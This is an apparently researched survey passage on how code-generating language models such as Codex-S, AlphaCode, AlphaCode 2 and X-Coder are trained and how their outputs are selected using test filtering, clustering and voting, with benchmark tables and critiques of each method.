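Programs that gave no wrong answers often still failed because they exceeded the limit of three seconds per test. Counting them as correct would have raised the 1,000-sample score from 3.2 to 5.9 percent on the competition problems and from 3.7 to 7.9 percent on the interview-level ones. Filtering on the example tests can't remove many slow programs, since the printed examples are usually small enough for them to finish.

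### How much did the solvability filter help?

Unlike Codex, Codex-S was fine-tuned on problems in HumanEval's format, with solutions that passed tests, after a filter had removed some of the problems. Chen and colleagues report no run that leaves out only the filter, so its share of the 8.9-point gain is unknown. They also don't report how many of the 50,000 problems remained after filtering.

The closest imitation of Codex-S suggests that this kind of data can help without the filter. Christopoulou and colleagues fine-tuned their 317-million-parameter model on a similar mix of 49,000 traced functions and human solutions to contest problems. They describe no check that a model could solve the problems. HumanEval scores rose from 17.1 to 19.5 percent with one sample and from 34.6 to 40.8 percent with 100. These gains are less than half the average for Codex-S, but the model and the data also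 differed, so the missing filter may not be the reason.

More recent work supports the idea that problems a model never solves are often flawed. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of bug fixes and other changes from real software projects. In one training set, a 9-billion-parameter model failed 77 tasks on all eight attempts, and 57 of these (74 percent) had a test that rejected correct fixes. Among tasks the model sometimes solved, 20 percent had such a test. Often the task description left out something the test required. In one case, adding a sentence to the description raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

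Replacing the never-solved tasks with solvable ones didn't help. After reinforcement learning, the model gained an average of 0.9 points across two benchmarks, compared with 1.4 when the team left the unsolved tasks in. It gained 3.9 points when the team audited the tests and repaired or removed the faulty tasks.

This result may not apply to Codex-S, which was trained differently. The reinforcement learning in that experiment relies on differences between attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, the model learns almost nothing, so removing the task changes little. Codex-S was trained on human solutions, where an ambiguous problem counts as much as any other, so removing it could help more. Removing a hard but well-posed problem also does more harm, because the model loses a human solution that it could hardly ever have produced itself.

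Two other experiments found gains from filtering by success rate, but neither isolates the effect of the Codex-S rule. *SWE-Master* (2026) dropped tasks that a model always or never solved, and its fine-tuned model resolved 57.8 percent of software issues, up from 54.2 percent without the filter. Both versions trained only on successful attempts, so never-solved tasks contributed no training data to either. The gain must have come from dropping the always-solved tasks, which Codex-S kept.

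In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, to screen contest-style problems for reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the problem if its pass@16 was at least 0.5. Training on the filtered data gave consistently better LiveCodeBench scores over 100 steps, which they attribute to removing faulty tests that reject correct code. The rule is ambiguous because the standard estimate of pass@16 from 16 samples is either 0 or 1. They may have required at least one correct solution, as in Codex-S, or at least half to be correct. Using a strong model makes the filter more reliable, since the model's failures are more likely to mean that the problem is faulty.

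### RepoST: adding solutions written by models

Tracing functions requires installing whole projects, which often fails. *REPOST* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by copying a function and the code it depends on into a separate script. GPT-4o assembles the script, replaces outside services and files with simple stand-ins, and writes test inputs. A new version of the function passes if it behaves like the original on those inputs. After automatic checks and repairs, this produced 7,415 functions from 824 GitHub projects, with about six tests each.

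The team then compared training on human solutions alone with adding model-written programs that pass the tests, a comparison the Codex experiments lacked. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on three versions of the data. The first contained only the original functions, the second added the model's own passing programs, and the third instead added passing programs from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a program failed, the model that wrote it got a chance to fix it using the error message. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one sample. RepoEval is a benchmark of functions from real projects.

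| Training data | StarCoder2, HumanEval | StarCoder2, RepoEval | Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder, RepoEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 34.8 | 33.0 | 79.3 | 38.1 |
| Human solutions | 37.2 | 33.8 | 80.5 | 39.9 |
| Human and own solutions | 39.6 | 34.6 | 84.8 | 40.8 |
| Human and stronger models' solutions | 40.2 | 35.1 | 84.8 | 41.6 |

Adding tested programs helped in every column. The advantage of the stronger models' programs over the model's own is less certain. On HumanEval, it was one problem out of 164 for StarCoder2 and none for Qwen2.5-Coder. On the team's own set of 296 test functions, it was two problems for each model. The differences mostly favor the stronger models' programs, but they are small enough that another training run might reverse some of them.

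Part of the gains may come from the larger number of programs. Each model went through its data once, so adding programs also meant more training. The stronger models also supplied more programs. Together they solved 3,606 of the functions, compared with 1,573 for StarCoder2 and 1,708 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Xie and colleagues didn't compare sets of equal size, so their results can't show how much of the gains came from better solutions and how much from having more of them.

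By the same counts, keeping only the functions that StarCoder2 solved would have discarded almost four-fifths of the data. Filtering with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together would still have discarded half. The team instead kept the human solution for every function. Many of the unsolved functions were probably reasonable problems. Nine computer science students tried 27 functions built by the same method and solved 22, although some needed more than five attempts.

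## AlphaCode: many samples, ten submissions

DeepMind's AlphaCode (February 2022) runs tests on its own answers to a new problem and then submits at most ten, whereas the Codex-S team used tests to choose training problems. With this method, a model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts can still solve it in a contest, if it makes enough attempts and the correct answer is selected more reliably than by chance.

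Li and colleagues trained five versions of AlphaCode, from 300 million to 41 billion parameters, first on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code and then on the human submissions in CodeContests. The training data included no model-written programs. They redesigned the model to write programs faster. The 1-billion-parameter version produced 4.74 samples per second on one of Google's AI chips, compared with 0.37 for a version with the standard design, and solved about as many problems.

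### Learning from wrong submissions

More than half of the submissions in CodeContests are wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach a model to imitate them, but throwing them out would waste a lot of code that reads the input properly and is mostly correct. Li and colleagues kept and labeled them, a method called value conditioning. Each training prompt starts with lines giving the problem's difficulty rating, the type of algorithm, the programming language, and whether the submission was correct. When AlphaCode answers a new problem, the prompt always has the "correct" label. During training, the model also had to predict from its internal state whether a submission was correct, which is called value prediction.

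Li and colleagues sampled with the "incorrect" label instead to check whether the label mattered. The share of problems solved with ten submissions fell, but pass@k didn't. They suggest that with this label the model writes more programs that pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones.

### Tempering

CodeContests has relatively few training problems, so a large model can easily overfit. Tempering counters this by dividing the token scores by a temperature during training as well as during sampling. Li and colleagues used 0.2. If there are two possible tokens and the right one scores 1 point higher, its probability would normally be 0.73, but at a temperature of 0.2 it is 0.993. The loss is then close to zero, so training does little to push the scores further apart.

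AlphaCode was trained at a temperature of 0.2 and samples at 0.25, so its samples are a little more varied than the distribution it was trained to produce. Its sampling temperature is therefore not as low as it looks next to the 0.8 or 1 that suited Codex.

### GOLD

The standard loss goes to infinity as the probability of a training solution goes to zero, so the model has to assign some probability to every human solution it trains on, however odd. A contestant needs only one correct solution, but the average CodeContests problem has hundreds.

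Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, describe this as a conflict between recall and precision. (They apply the words to a model's outputs instead of a filter's decisions.) Training rewards the model for covering everything a human might write, while users judge it by whether what it does write is good. Their method, GOLD, multiplies each token's push on the weights by the probability P that the model already gives that token:

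standard: ∇ log P  GOLD: P ∇ log P

Since P ∇ log P equals ∇P, GOLD in effect maximizes the sum of the probabilities instead of the sum of their logs. Suppose 60 percent of human solutions to a problem start with one token, 30 percent with another and 10 percent with a third. A model minimizes the standard loss by matching those shares, but maximizes the GOLD objective by always choosing the first token.

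That would be a poor choice for a system that relies on variety. Li and colleagues therefore used a milder weight, the square root of P, and never let it fall below 0.05. In the same example, the best shares become 78, 20 and 2 percent, so the model favors the common solutions but still produces the others.

Training with GOLD can improve a model's output while worsening its perplexity, a standard measure of how unlikely the model finds the human-written answers. In one of Pang and He's experiments, on writing questions about a text, the quality score rose from 14.2 to 16.1 while perplexity rose from 29 to 158. Li and colleagues saw something similar in an early AlphaCode run. The loss on held-out problems started rising after about 50,000 steps, normally a sign of overfitting, but the model kept solving more problems. The Codex-S team stopped training when held-out loss leveled off, so they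 may have stopped too early.

Li and colleagues added the methods one at a time to the 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of validation problems solved with ten submissions.

| Added to the previous row | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.7 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| Guessing masked words in the problem statement | 6.6 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
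| Tempering | 7.7 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| Random tags and ratings in the prompt | 6.8 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| Value conditioning and prediction | 10.6 | 20.2 | 23.2 |
| GOLD | 12.4 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Clustering | 12.2 | 24.1 | 28.4 |

The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the techniques were added. Value conditioning and prediction helped most with few samples, when each program matters more, and clustering helped most with many. Random tags slightly lowered the solve rate at 1,000 samples but raised it at 100,000.

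### From a million programs to ten

AlphaCode first generates a million programs, varied so that they don't all share the same mistake. Half are in Python and half are in C++. Each prompt includes a random difficulty rating and random tags, such as "greedy" or "binary search", because Codeforces doesn't reveal the real ones during a contest.

The tags change what the model writes. On a problem that asks for two numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide a given prime, 29 of 2,048 samples were correct with the tag "number theory", compared with 9 for "brute force". Across the validation problems, though, the model solved 13.5 percent with 1,024 samples when each sample got new random tags, and 13.3 percent with the true tags. Using one random set for all of a problem's samples gave 11.9 percent, so most of the benefit seems to come from varying the tags between samples.

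Next, the system runs every program on the example tests. On average, 0.73 percent of the 41-billion-parameter model's samples passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. The number varied a lot by problem, and on 9 of the 117 validation problems, none of the million programs passed.

Many of the surviving programs behave the same way even though their code differs, so ten picked at random could include the same mistake several times. To avoid this, Li and colleagues trained a second model to generate new test inputs from a problem statement. The system runs the surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and clusters programs that give identical outputs. Clustering doesn't require the correct outputs, which are unknown, and even invalid inputs can help separate programs that behave differently.

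Finally, AlphaCode submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it returns to the largest and takes another program. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to produce the same outputs, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. If 5 percent of the surviving programs are correct, ten random picks would include a correct one 40 percent of the time. But if those correct programs form the third-largest cluster, the third submission solves the problem.

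### Ten times the samples, a few more points

The next table shows how the 41-billion-parameter model did with ten submissions per problem. Li and colleagues give no test result for a million samples.

| Samples per problem | Validation | Validation, clustering | Test | Test, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 29.6% |
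| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% | – | – |

On the validation problems, 100,000 samples with clustering did about as well as a million without it. The 21.0 percent at the top looks partly like luck. Out of 1,000 samples, only about seven pass the example tests on average, so the system can often submit them all, and clustering makes little difference. With 1,000 samples, clustering added only 0.8 percentage points on the test problems, and nothing for the smaller model.

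The growth is roughly log-linear. Each tenfold increase in samples adds about the same number of percentage points, averaging 4.4 with clustering. This is the pattern to expect if the problems' success rates are spread fairly evenly over the powers of ten, because a problem that the model solves once in N attempts takes on the order of N samples. Progress by sampling alone is therefore very slow. At that rate, reaching 50 percent would take about four billion samples per problem, and probably more, because the curve flattens slightly at the largest sample counts.

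Better models gain more from extra samples. Without clustering, the 1-billion-parameter model's solve rate rose 3.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in samples, and the 41-billion-parameter model's rose 5.0. The larger model solved 23.9 percent of the problems with 10,000 samples, about as many as the smaller model solved with a million. Larger models need more computing for each sample, but Li and colleagues found that they eventually solve more problems even with the same total computing for sampling.

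The validation scores are somewhat too high because the CodeContests tests accept many programs that are too slow for a real contest. The 41-billion-parameter model appeared to solve 32 percent of the hardest validation problems, rated 3200 or more, but 17 percent of those rated 1200 to 1500. Li and colleagues attribute the high score on the hardest problems to the tests accepting slow programs and to the small number of problems, with eight in the hardest group. On the test set, the model solved none of the twelve hardest problems.

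### Ten Codeforces contests

Codeforces' own judge is stricter, so the team also submitted programs there. They simulated entering all ten contests from December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants, with 7,500 AI chips drawing samples throughout each contest. They submitted the programs after the contests had ended and estimated the time penalties.

AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3 percent on average, slightly below the middle. Its average result in a single contest ranged from the top 21 percent to the top 74 percent. Li and colleagues estimate its rating at 1238, higher than that of 72 percent of users who had competed in the previous six months. They suggest that the rating looks better than the average rank because strong contestants enter more often. Hardware speed also affects the rank through the time penalty. The average would have been the top 48.4 percent with no penalty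 and the top 77.2 percent with the maximum penalty.

AlphaCode solved mostly easy problems. With a limit of ten submissions per problem, the hardest it solved was rated 1700. Codeforces doesn't impose this limit, and without it AlphaCode also solved a problem rated 1800, after 91 wrong submissions. Its average rank improved to 48.8 percent, but it used about 29 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4.

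The setup gave AlphaCode a small advantage on problems with several right answers. The example in such a problem's statement may show an unusual answer, so the team replaced the example output with the one that human solutions most often gave. This kept the filter from rejecting good programs. It affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved.

### Davis's objection

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, called the system astonishing but saw "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in it. He argued that the number of samples needed probably grows exponentially with program length, so if 20 lines take a million samples, 200 lines might take 10^60. He also objected that AlphaCode depends completely on the examples that come with each problem. Human contestants could usually manage without the examples, but he expected that removing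 them would cut AlphaCode's success rate by a factor of about 100.

The paper's figures partly support the factor of 100. On problems that the largest model solved, 1.47 percent of samples passed the examples. If the filter keeps every correct program, it makes a random pick about 70 times as likely to be correct. But removing the filter needn't reduce the share of problems solved by as much, because a model can solve easy problems without it. About 12 percent of the 1-billion-parameter model's samples solved the easy problem Mocha and Math, so at least one of ten random submissions would be correct 73 percent of the time.

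Li and colleagues plot AlphaCode's results without the filter but don't list them. They do list results for Codex on APPS with five submissions, chosen either blindly or from the programs that passed the examples out of 1,000:

| Problems | Blind | Filtered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 9.65% | 24.52% | 2.5 |
| Interview | 0.51% | 3.23% | 6 |
| Competition | 0.09% | 3.08% | 34 |

Davis's estimate is therefore much too high for easy problems but the right order of magnitude for the hardest ones. The ratio is about 150 with a single submission on the competition problems.

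The examples are also in the model's prompt, as part of the problem statement. When the team removed them from the prompt, the share of problems that the 1-billion-parameter model solved with 1,024 samples fell from 13.8 to 10.4 percent. The model therefore still solved about three quarters as many problems without them. The filter still used the examples, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of losing the filter.

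AlphaCode's samples clearly depend on what the problem statement asks for. In one test, 17.1 percent of samples solved a problem that asked for the largest product of two neighboring numbers in a list. When the team changed the wording to ask for the smallest product, only 0.1 percent still solved the original problem.

Li and colleagues didn't measure how the number of samples needed grows with program length. Davis's estimate of 10^60 follows if the model has a fixed, independent chance of getting each line right. One success in a million for a 20-line program implies a chance of about 50 percent per line. At 99 percent per line, a 200-line program would be correct 13 percent of the time. The number of samples grows exponentially with length in both cases, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the model's accuracy per line, and models have improved a great deal since 2022.

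Davis later added that all the contest problems he had looked at give their input in the same form, with the number of cases on the first line. AlphaCode might fail if that changed. The paper has some indirect evidence against this. Removing the section of the problem statement that describes the input and output cut the solve rate from 13.8 to 4.8 percent, even though the examples remained. If the model had relied on a fixed format, the drop should have been smaller. Part of the drop may come from losing other information in that section, such as the size of the input.

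### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor built on Gemini Pro, a general-purpose model. The team fine-tuned it twice with GOLD, first on 30 million human programs for about 15,000 problems, and then briefly on a different, higher-quality dataset that the report doesn't describe. They made several versions with different training settings and divided the samples among them for variety. All the samples were in C++, which the team found gave better programs than Python.

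AlphaCode 2's later steps are mostly the same as AlphaCode's. The example tests remove about 95 percent of up to a million samples, which leaves 50,000 on average, and the system keeps the ten largest clusters. AlphaCode 2 adds a scoring model, also a fine-tuned Gemini Pro, that estimates how likely each program is to be correct. The system submits the highest-scoring program from each cluster. Programs in a cluster agree on all the generated inputs, so the scoring model can help only when they differ in some other way, such as in speed or on a rare case that the inputs missed.

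AlphaCode 2 solved 43 percent of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests with up to ten submissions, while AlphaCode solved 25 percent. Google DeepMind estimates that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85 percent of contestants, up from 46 percent for AlphaCode. Like AlphaCode's, its solve rate rose roughly log-linearly with the number of samples, but from a much higher starting point. It matched AlphaCode's million-sample result with about 100 samples, and Google DeepMind describes it as more than 10,000 times as sample efficient.

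The report has no experiments that separate the effects of the new base model, the new data and the scoring model, but the figure of 100 samples suggests that most of the gain comes from a model that writes better programs. If 5 percent of the samples pass the example tests, only about five programs remain, and the system can submit them all, so clustering and scoring can't contribute much. It's unclear how much computing this saved, because Google DeepMind doesn't say how large Gemini Pro is or how much computing each sample takes.

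AlphaCode 2 still had the dependence that Davis criticized. Google DeepMind says the system "relies heavily on being able to filter out obviously bad code samples" and was too expensive to run at scale. When people working with it specified additional properties to filter on, it rose above the 90th percentile.

### Selection with stronger models

OpenAI provided the first good test of Davis's objection on a much stronger model. By then, competitive programming had become a standard benchmark for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, which OpenAI fine-tuned for the 2024 IOI and combined with a selection procedure like AlphaCode's. In simulated Codeforces contests, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without any filter, 2092 after rejecting programs that failed the example tests, and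 2214 with the full procedure. The examples still helped a lot, but even the unfiltered rating was far above AlphaCode's 1238.

Choosing which programs to submit remained difficult on harder problems. At the IOI, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and could submit 50 per problem. It scored 213 points, while random picks would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem it would have scored 362, so the selection procedure achieved just over a quarter of the possible gain over random picks.

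AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest cluster can also fail. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) drew 5,000 programs from GPT-OSS-120B for each part of the 2025 IOI problems. Submitting from the largest clusters first scored 299.9 points, no better than random picks, which scored 300.1. When correct programs are very rare, programs that share a mistake easily form a larger cluster than the correct ones. Having the model compare pairs of programs from different clusters, then ranking the clusters by wins, raised the score to 446.8, enough for a gold medal.

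OpenAI's o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2724 without a hand-built selection procedure. On the 2024 IOI problems, OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs per problem, submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most compute, and scored 395.6 points. While reasoning, o3 runs its code on the example tests. When that isn't enough, it often writes a slow but simple second program and compares the two programs' outputs on small random inputs.

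## Puzzles and tests written by the model itself

Codex-S and AlphaCode both learned from problems that people had written, and the supply of good ones is limited. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had language models write the problems as well as the solutions. They used a Python interpreter to check the solutions, then fine-tuned models on the ones that worked.

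### Programming puzzles

A problem in English can be ambiguous, and its tests can be wrong. To avoid this, the team used programming puzzles. A puzzle is a function f that checks an answer, and a solution is a function g whose output makes f(g()) true. Codex wrote this short one:

```python
def f(c: int):
    return c + 50000 == 174653
```

It also wrote a solution:

```python
def g():
    return 174653 - 50000
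```

Another of its puzzles asks for a palindrome that contains exactly 4,600 copies each of "Hello", "there" and "you!".

A puzzle needs no separate tests, because f defines what counts as correct. One generated puzzle called the perimeter of a triangle a "side", but it still had correct solutions. Precision stays at 100 percent even on problems that the model rarely solves, which isn't true of ordinary tests. But the check covers only the inputs that come with the puzzle, so a solution to the palindrome puzzle may not work for other words.

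### From puzzles to training data

The team started from P3, a public collection with 155 training puzzles and 228 test puzzles. Of the test puzzles, 150 are HumanEval problems in puzzle form. Each round had five steps:

1. Show the model a random selection of training puzzles, without solutions, and let it continue the list. Codex typically saw 43 puzzles at a time.
2. Remove duplicates, invalid code and trivial puzzles. A puzzle that asks for a whole number is trivial if any number from −10 to 100 solves it. This step removed about half of the puzzles.
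3. Show the model five solved examples and draw 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, at temperature 0.9.
4. Run every attempt with a one-second limit, and keep at most the eight shortest correct solutions to each puzzle.
5. Fine-tune a model on the puzzles paired with these solutions, going through the data once.

The fourth step filters problems and training solutions at the same time, since a puzzle drops out if all 128 attempts fail.

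Haluptzok and colleagues used three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model. Each produced 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs in the first round and a million in the second. Codex produced a million pairs in one round, which the team used to train GPT-Neo because they couldn't fine-tune Codex. With at most eight solutions per puzzle, a million pairs require at least 125,000 puzzles and 16 million attempts.

The table shows how the largest GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, did on the 228 test puzzles.

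| Training data | Pairs | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.5% |
| Human puzzles with checked Codex solutions | 635 | 10.5% |
| Checked pairs from GPT-Neo 125M | 1 million | 15.4% |
| Checked pairs from GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1 million | 18.9% |
| Its own checked pairs | 1 million | 20.6% |
| Unchecked pairs from Codex | 1 million | 21.5% |
| Checked pairs from Codex | 1 million | 38.2% |

Training the model on its own puzzle-solution pairs, after an interpreter had checked them, raised its score from about 17 puzzles solved to 47. Even pairs from a model one-twentieth its size doubled the score, because the interpreter had removed the pairs that failed. Larger models also wrote more varied puzzles, which may be one reason their data helped more.

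The test puzzles have the same format as the training data, so these gains may not carry over to problems written in English. Haluptzok and colleagues warn that training on millions of puzzles might make a model worse at understanding English.

### Checked and unchecked Codex pairs

The last two rows of the table show the effect of checking. Both sets contain a million pairs written by Codex, and the team trained the same model on each. Checking raised the score by 16.7 percentage points, or about 38 puzzles. The checked pairs also worked better for the two smaller GPT-Neo models. The unchecked set was larger, with 113 million tokens against 98 million, so the amount of text can't explain the difference.

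The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from correct solutions. Checking also removed every puzzle that Codex failed to solve, and longer puzzles are harder to solve, so the checked puzzles are shorter on average. The unchecked set probably includes many puzzles that are very hard or have no solution. The team could have separated the two effects by training a model on wrong solutions to the checked puzzles, but they report no such run.

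The unchecked set also took less sampling to make, with one attempt per pair compared with 128 attempts per puzzle for the checked set. The result therefore shows the value of checking when the number of training pairs is fixed, but not when the amount of sampling is fixed.

### Why they stopped after two rounds

GPT-Neo improved a lot after the first round and only slightly after the second, although the second round had 40 times as many pairs. Haluptzok and colleagues stopped there because another round would have cost too much for such a small gain. They suggest performance may have plateaued. One possible reason is that the prompts always came from the same 155 training puzzles, so new puzzles kept resembling old ones. The filter also removed any puzzle that was too hard for the model that wrote it.

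### Adding English, and tests to go with it

Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, used problems in English, so they also needed tests. They had Llama 2, a general-purpose Meta model, write 62,000 interview-style questions, and removing duplicates left about 52,000. For each question, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama wrote unit tests and ten solutions. The team kept the first solution that passed, which gave them about 14,000 questions with tests and a solution. They chose the small model because, with the same amount of compute, ten of its solutions worked better than fewer solutions from a 34-billion-parameter model.

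They then trained models with and without this data and tested them on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The data raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2 to 49.4 percent when the prompt included three solved examples, and from 20.4 to 40.2 percent when it included none. Much of the second gain probably came from learning the answer format, which the model sometimes got wrong without this data. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores hardly changed. The team reports no model trained on unfiltered solutions, so these results don't show whether filtering with tests helped.

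*SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of choosing 15,600 of a model's own solutions for fine-tuning. The model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, also wrote the tasks and tests.

| Solutions in the training data | Share passing the model's tests | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 45.7% |
| Only failing | 0% | 57.9% |
| Random | 24% | 61.6% |
| Only passing | 100% | 65.2% |

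Filtering helped, even though the same model wrote both the solutions and the tests. But the gain over training on random solutions was only about six problems out of 164. Using 27,700 random solutions instead of 15,600 made no difference. Training on failing solutions also helped a lot, perhaps because they still taught the model how to respond to an instruction, and some may have been correct programs that failed an incorrect test. As with the Codex puzzles, the filter may have favored easier tasks.

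### When the tests and the solution share a mistake

Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, so the answer for 5, 5, 3 is 3. A model that overlooks the repeated 5 may write a test that expects 5, and then a solution that sorts the list and returns the second item. The wrong solution passes and a correct one would fail, because the check only shows whether the solution agrees with the model's own test.

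*GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) got reliable expected outputs by running a known correct solution, much as Li and colleagues did for contest problems. But a newly invented problem has no known solution to run.

How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose each of 100 tasks has one right reading and one wrong one, and the model chooses the wrong one 20 percent of the time but makes no other mistakes.

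| How the model misreads | Tasks kept | Kept tasks with a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, one solution per task | 68 | 4 (6%) |
| Independently, ten solutions per task | 98 | 18 (18%) |
| Always on the same 20 tasks | 100 | 20 (20%) |

If the model always misreads the same tasks, the filter removes nothing. Drawing ten solutions, as Rozière and colleagues did, weakens the filter nearly as much even when the mistakes are independent, because if the tests are wrong, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of the ten solutions is wrong in the same way and passes.

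### Absolute Zero: letting a program define the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid wrong expected outputs by computing them. Their model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then solves three kinds of task:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
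- Given some input-output pairs and a short message in English, write a program that also works on the remaining pairs.

The second kind is a programming puzzle in which f runs the program and compares outputs. In the third kind, nothing checks the English message, so it may describe the program poorly, but the expected outputs are still correct for the program that produced them.

Zhao and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good outputs, instead of fine-tuning it on a filtered set. The model also receives a reward for proposing useful tasks. This reward is 1 − r, where r is the share of the model's attempts that solve the task, or zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875. This formula discourages the model from proposing trivial or impossible tasks.

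The training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 19.9 to 31.7 percent on LiveCodeBench and from 80.5 to 83.5 percent on HumanEval+. The trained model averaged 61.6 percent on three coding benchmarks, slightly above the 61.3 percent of the best comparable model trained on human-written coding problems. The program-writing task, the only one with an English description, seems to have mattered little for coding. Leaving it out lowered a general-purpose Qwen model's coding average only from 55.2 to 54.2 percent, but lowered its mathematics average by five points.

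### X-Coder: voting on the expected outputs

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) returned to contest-style problems in English, with much stronger models. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the tasks by combining topics and techniques from existing contest problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote test inputs. Both R1 and the open model Qwen3-235B wrote solutions, eight per task in the main dataset.

The team ran all the solutions on each input and took the most common output as the expected one. They then scored the solutions on half of the tests, giving more weight to larger inputs, and selected the best. In the strict version, they discarded the task unless the same solution also did best on the other half.

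The second half is a limited check because its expected outputs come from the same vote. If most solutions share a mistake, both halves contain it. The team also dropped the 37 percent of tasks on which GPT-5 failed every test. GPT-5 didn't take part in the vote, so this filter could catch some shared mistakes, though it could also remove some hard but valid tasks.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.4 percent on LiveCodeBench after fine-tuning on selected solutions to 64,000 tasks, compared with 47.0 percent after fine-tuning on unselected solutions. Adding tasks helped more than adding solutions per task. With 200,000 training pairs, one solution to each of 200,000 tasks gave 60.3 percent, while eight solutions to each of 25,000 tasks gave 52.5 percent.

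Wu and colleagues call the selected solutions verified, but they select the best-scoring solution even if it fails some tests. They report that only 24 percent of R1's solutions passed every voted test. They describe this figure once as covering selected solutions and once as covering single attempts, so it's unclear how many selected solutions failed at least one test.

### How often shared mistakes survive

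To measure how often the vote is wrong, Wu and colleagues applied it to 500 existing contest problems with known outputs. With 4, 8 and 16 solutions from R1, the voted output was wrong for 5.6, 5.3 and 4.9 percent of the tests. The error rate would have fallen much further if the solutions made mistakes independently. For example, if each had a 20 percent chance of being wrong, wrong solutions would form a majority in 5.8 percent of votes among 5 solutions, but only 0.3 percent of votes among 17. R1's solutions therefore probably tend to fail on the same tests. Problems with several right answers may account for some of the errors.

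Combining solutions from different models may help. In another test on 500 such problems, four R1 solutions gave the right output 89.9 percent of the time, and two from R1 with two from Qwen3 gave it 92.6 percent. The evidence is weak because the team didn't try four Qwen3 solutions, so Qwen3 may just be more accurate. The figure for four R1 solutions is also 4.5 points lower than in the first test, and the team doesn't explain why.

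The selected solutions had more errors than the voted outputs. The paper reports an error rate of 7.85 percent with eight candidates, meaning that the selected solution failed that share of the known tests on average. But 15 percent of the selected solutions failed at least one test, so a contest judge would have rejected them.

The team also checked 150 of the invented tasks by hand. They judged 90 percent of the tasks to be well defined and 87.3 percent to have a correct solution. The voted outputs were also correct for 87.3 percent of the tasks and wrong for the other 19. Nearly all of those 19 tasks asked for a function without specifying any input or output format, and their expected output was empty. Presumably the programs defined the function and printed nothing, so their outputs matched. Wu and colleagues added a rule that removes such cases. The audit may have missed subtler mistakes,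 which are harder to find by hand, especially in tasks that the team estimates are mostly as hard as Codeforces problems rated 2400 to 2600.

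## Repeated rounds: ReST-EM and the move to reinforcement learning

Haluptzok and colleagues ran their loop twice and gained little from the second round. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied repetition more closely in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), using larger models and human-written problems. Their method, ReST-EM, is the simplest version of the loop that trains a model on its own samples. In each round, they draw samples from the latest model but fine-tune the original base model on those that pass.

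### Earlier versions of the loop

Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration in 2017, in which a search procedure finds better outputs than the model would produce alone and the model then learns to imitate them. ReST-EM replaces the search with random sampling and a filter. The most similar methods, first used mostly on mathematics and translation, differ in how they sample and where each round starts.

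| Method | Solutions drawn per problem | Rounds | Each round fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | One, from the likeliest tokens | Several | The base model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as first named (2023) | Many, at random | One | – |
| ReST (2023) | Many, at random | Several | The previous round's model |
| ReST-EM (2023) | Many, at random | Several | The base model |

When a model fails a problem, STaR also shows it the correct answer and asks for a solution that reaches it. Singh and colleagues tried this and got many more solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. In code, the equivalent would be showing the model the expected outputs, which its program could print without solving the problem.

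### Why repeating the loop should help

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard method in statistics that alternates between two steps. Let r(x, y) be 1 if program y passes the tests for problem x, and 0 if it fails. The model's chance of passing is

P = Σ_y p(y | x) r(x, y)

The sum covers every possible program, so nobody can compute it. Expectation-maximization introduces a second distribution over programs, q, and uses an inequality that holds for any q that gives failing programs no weight:

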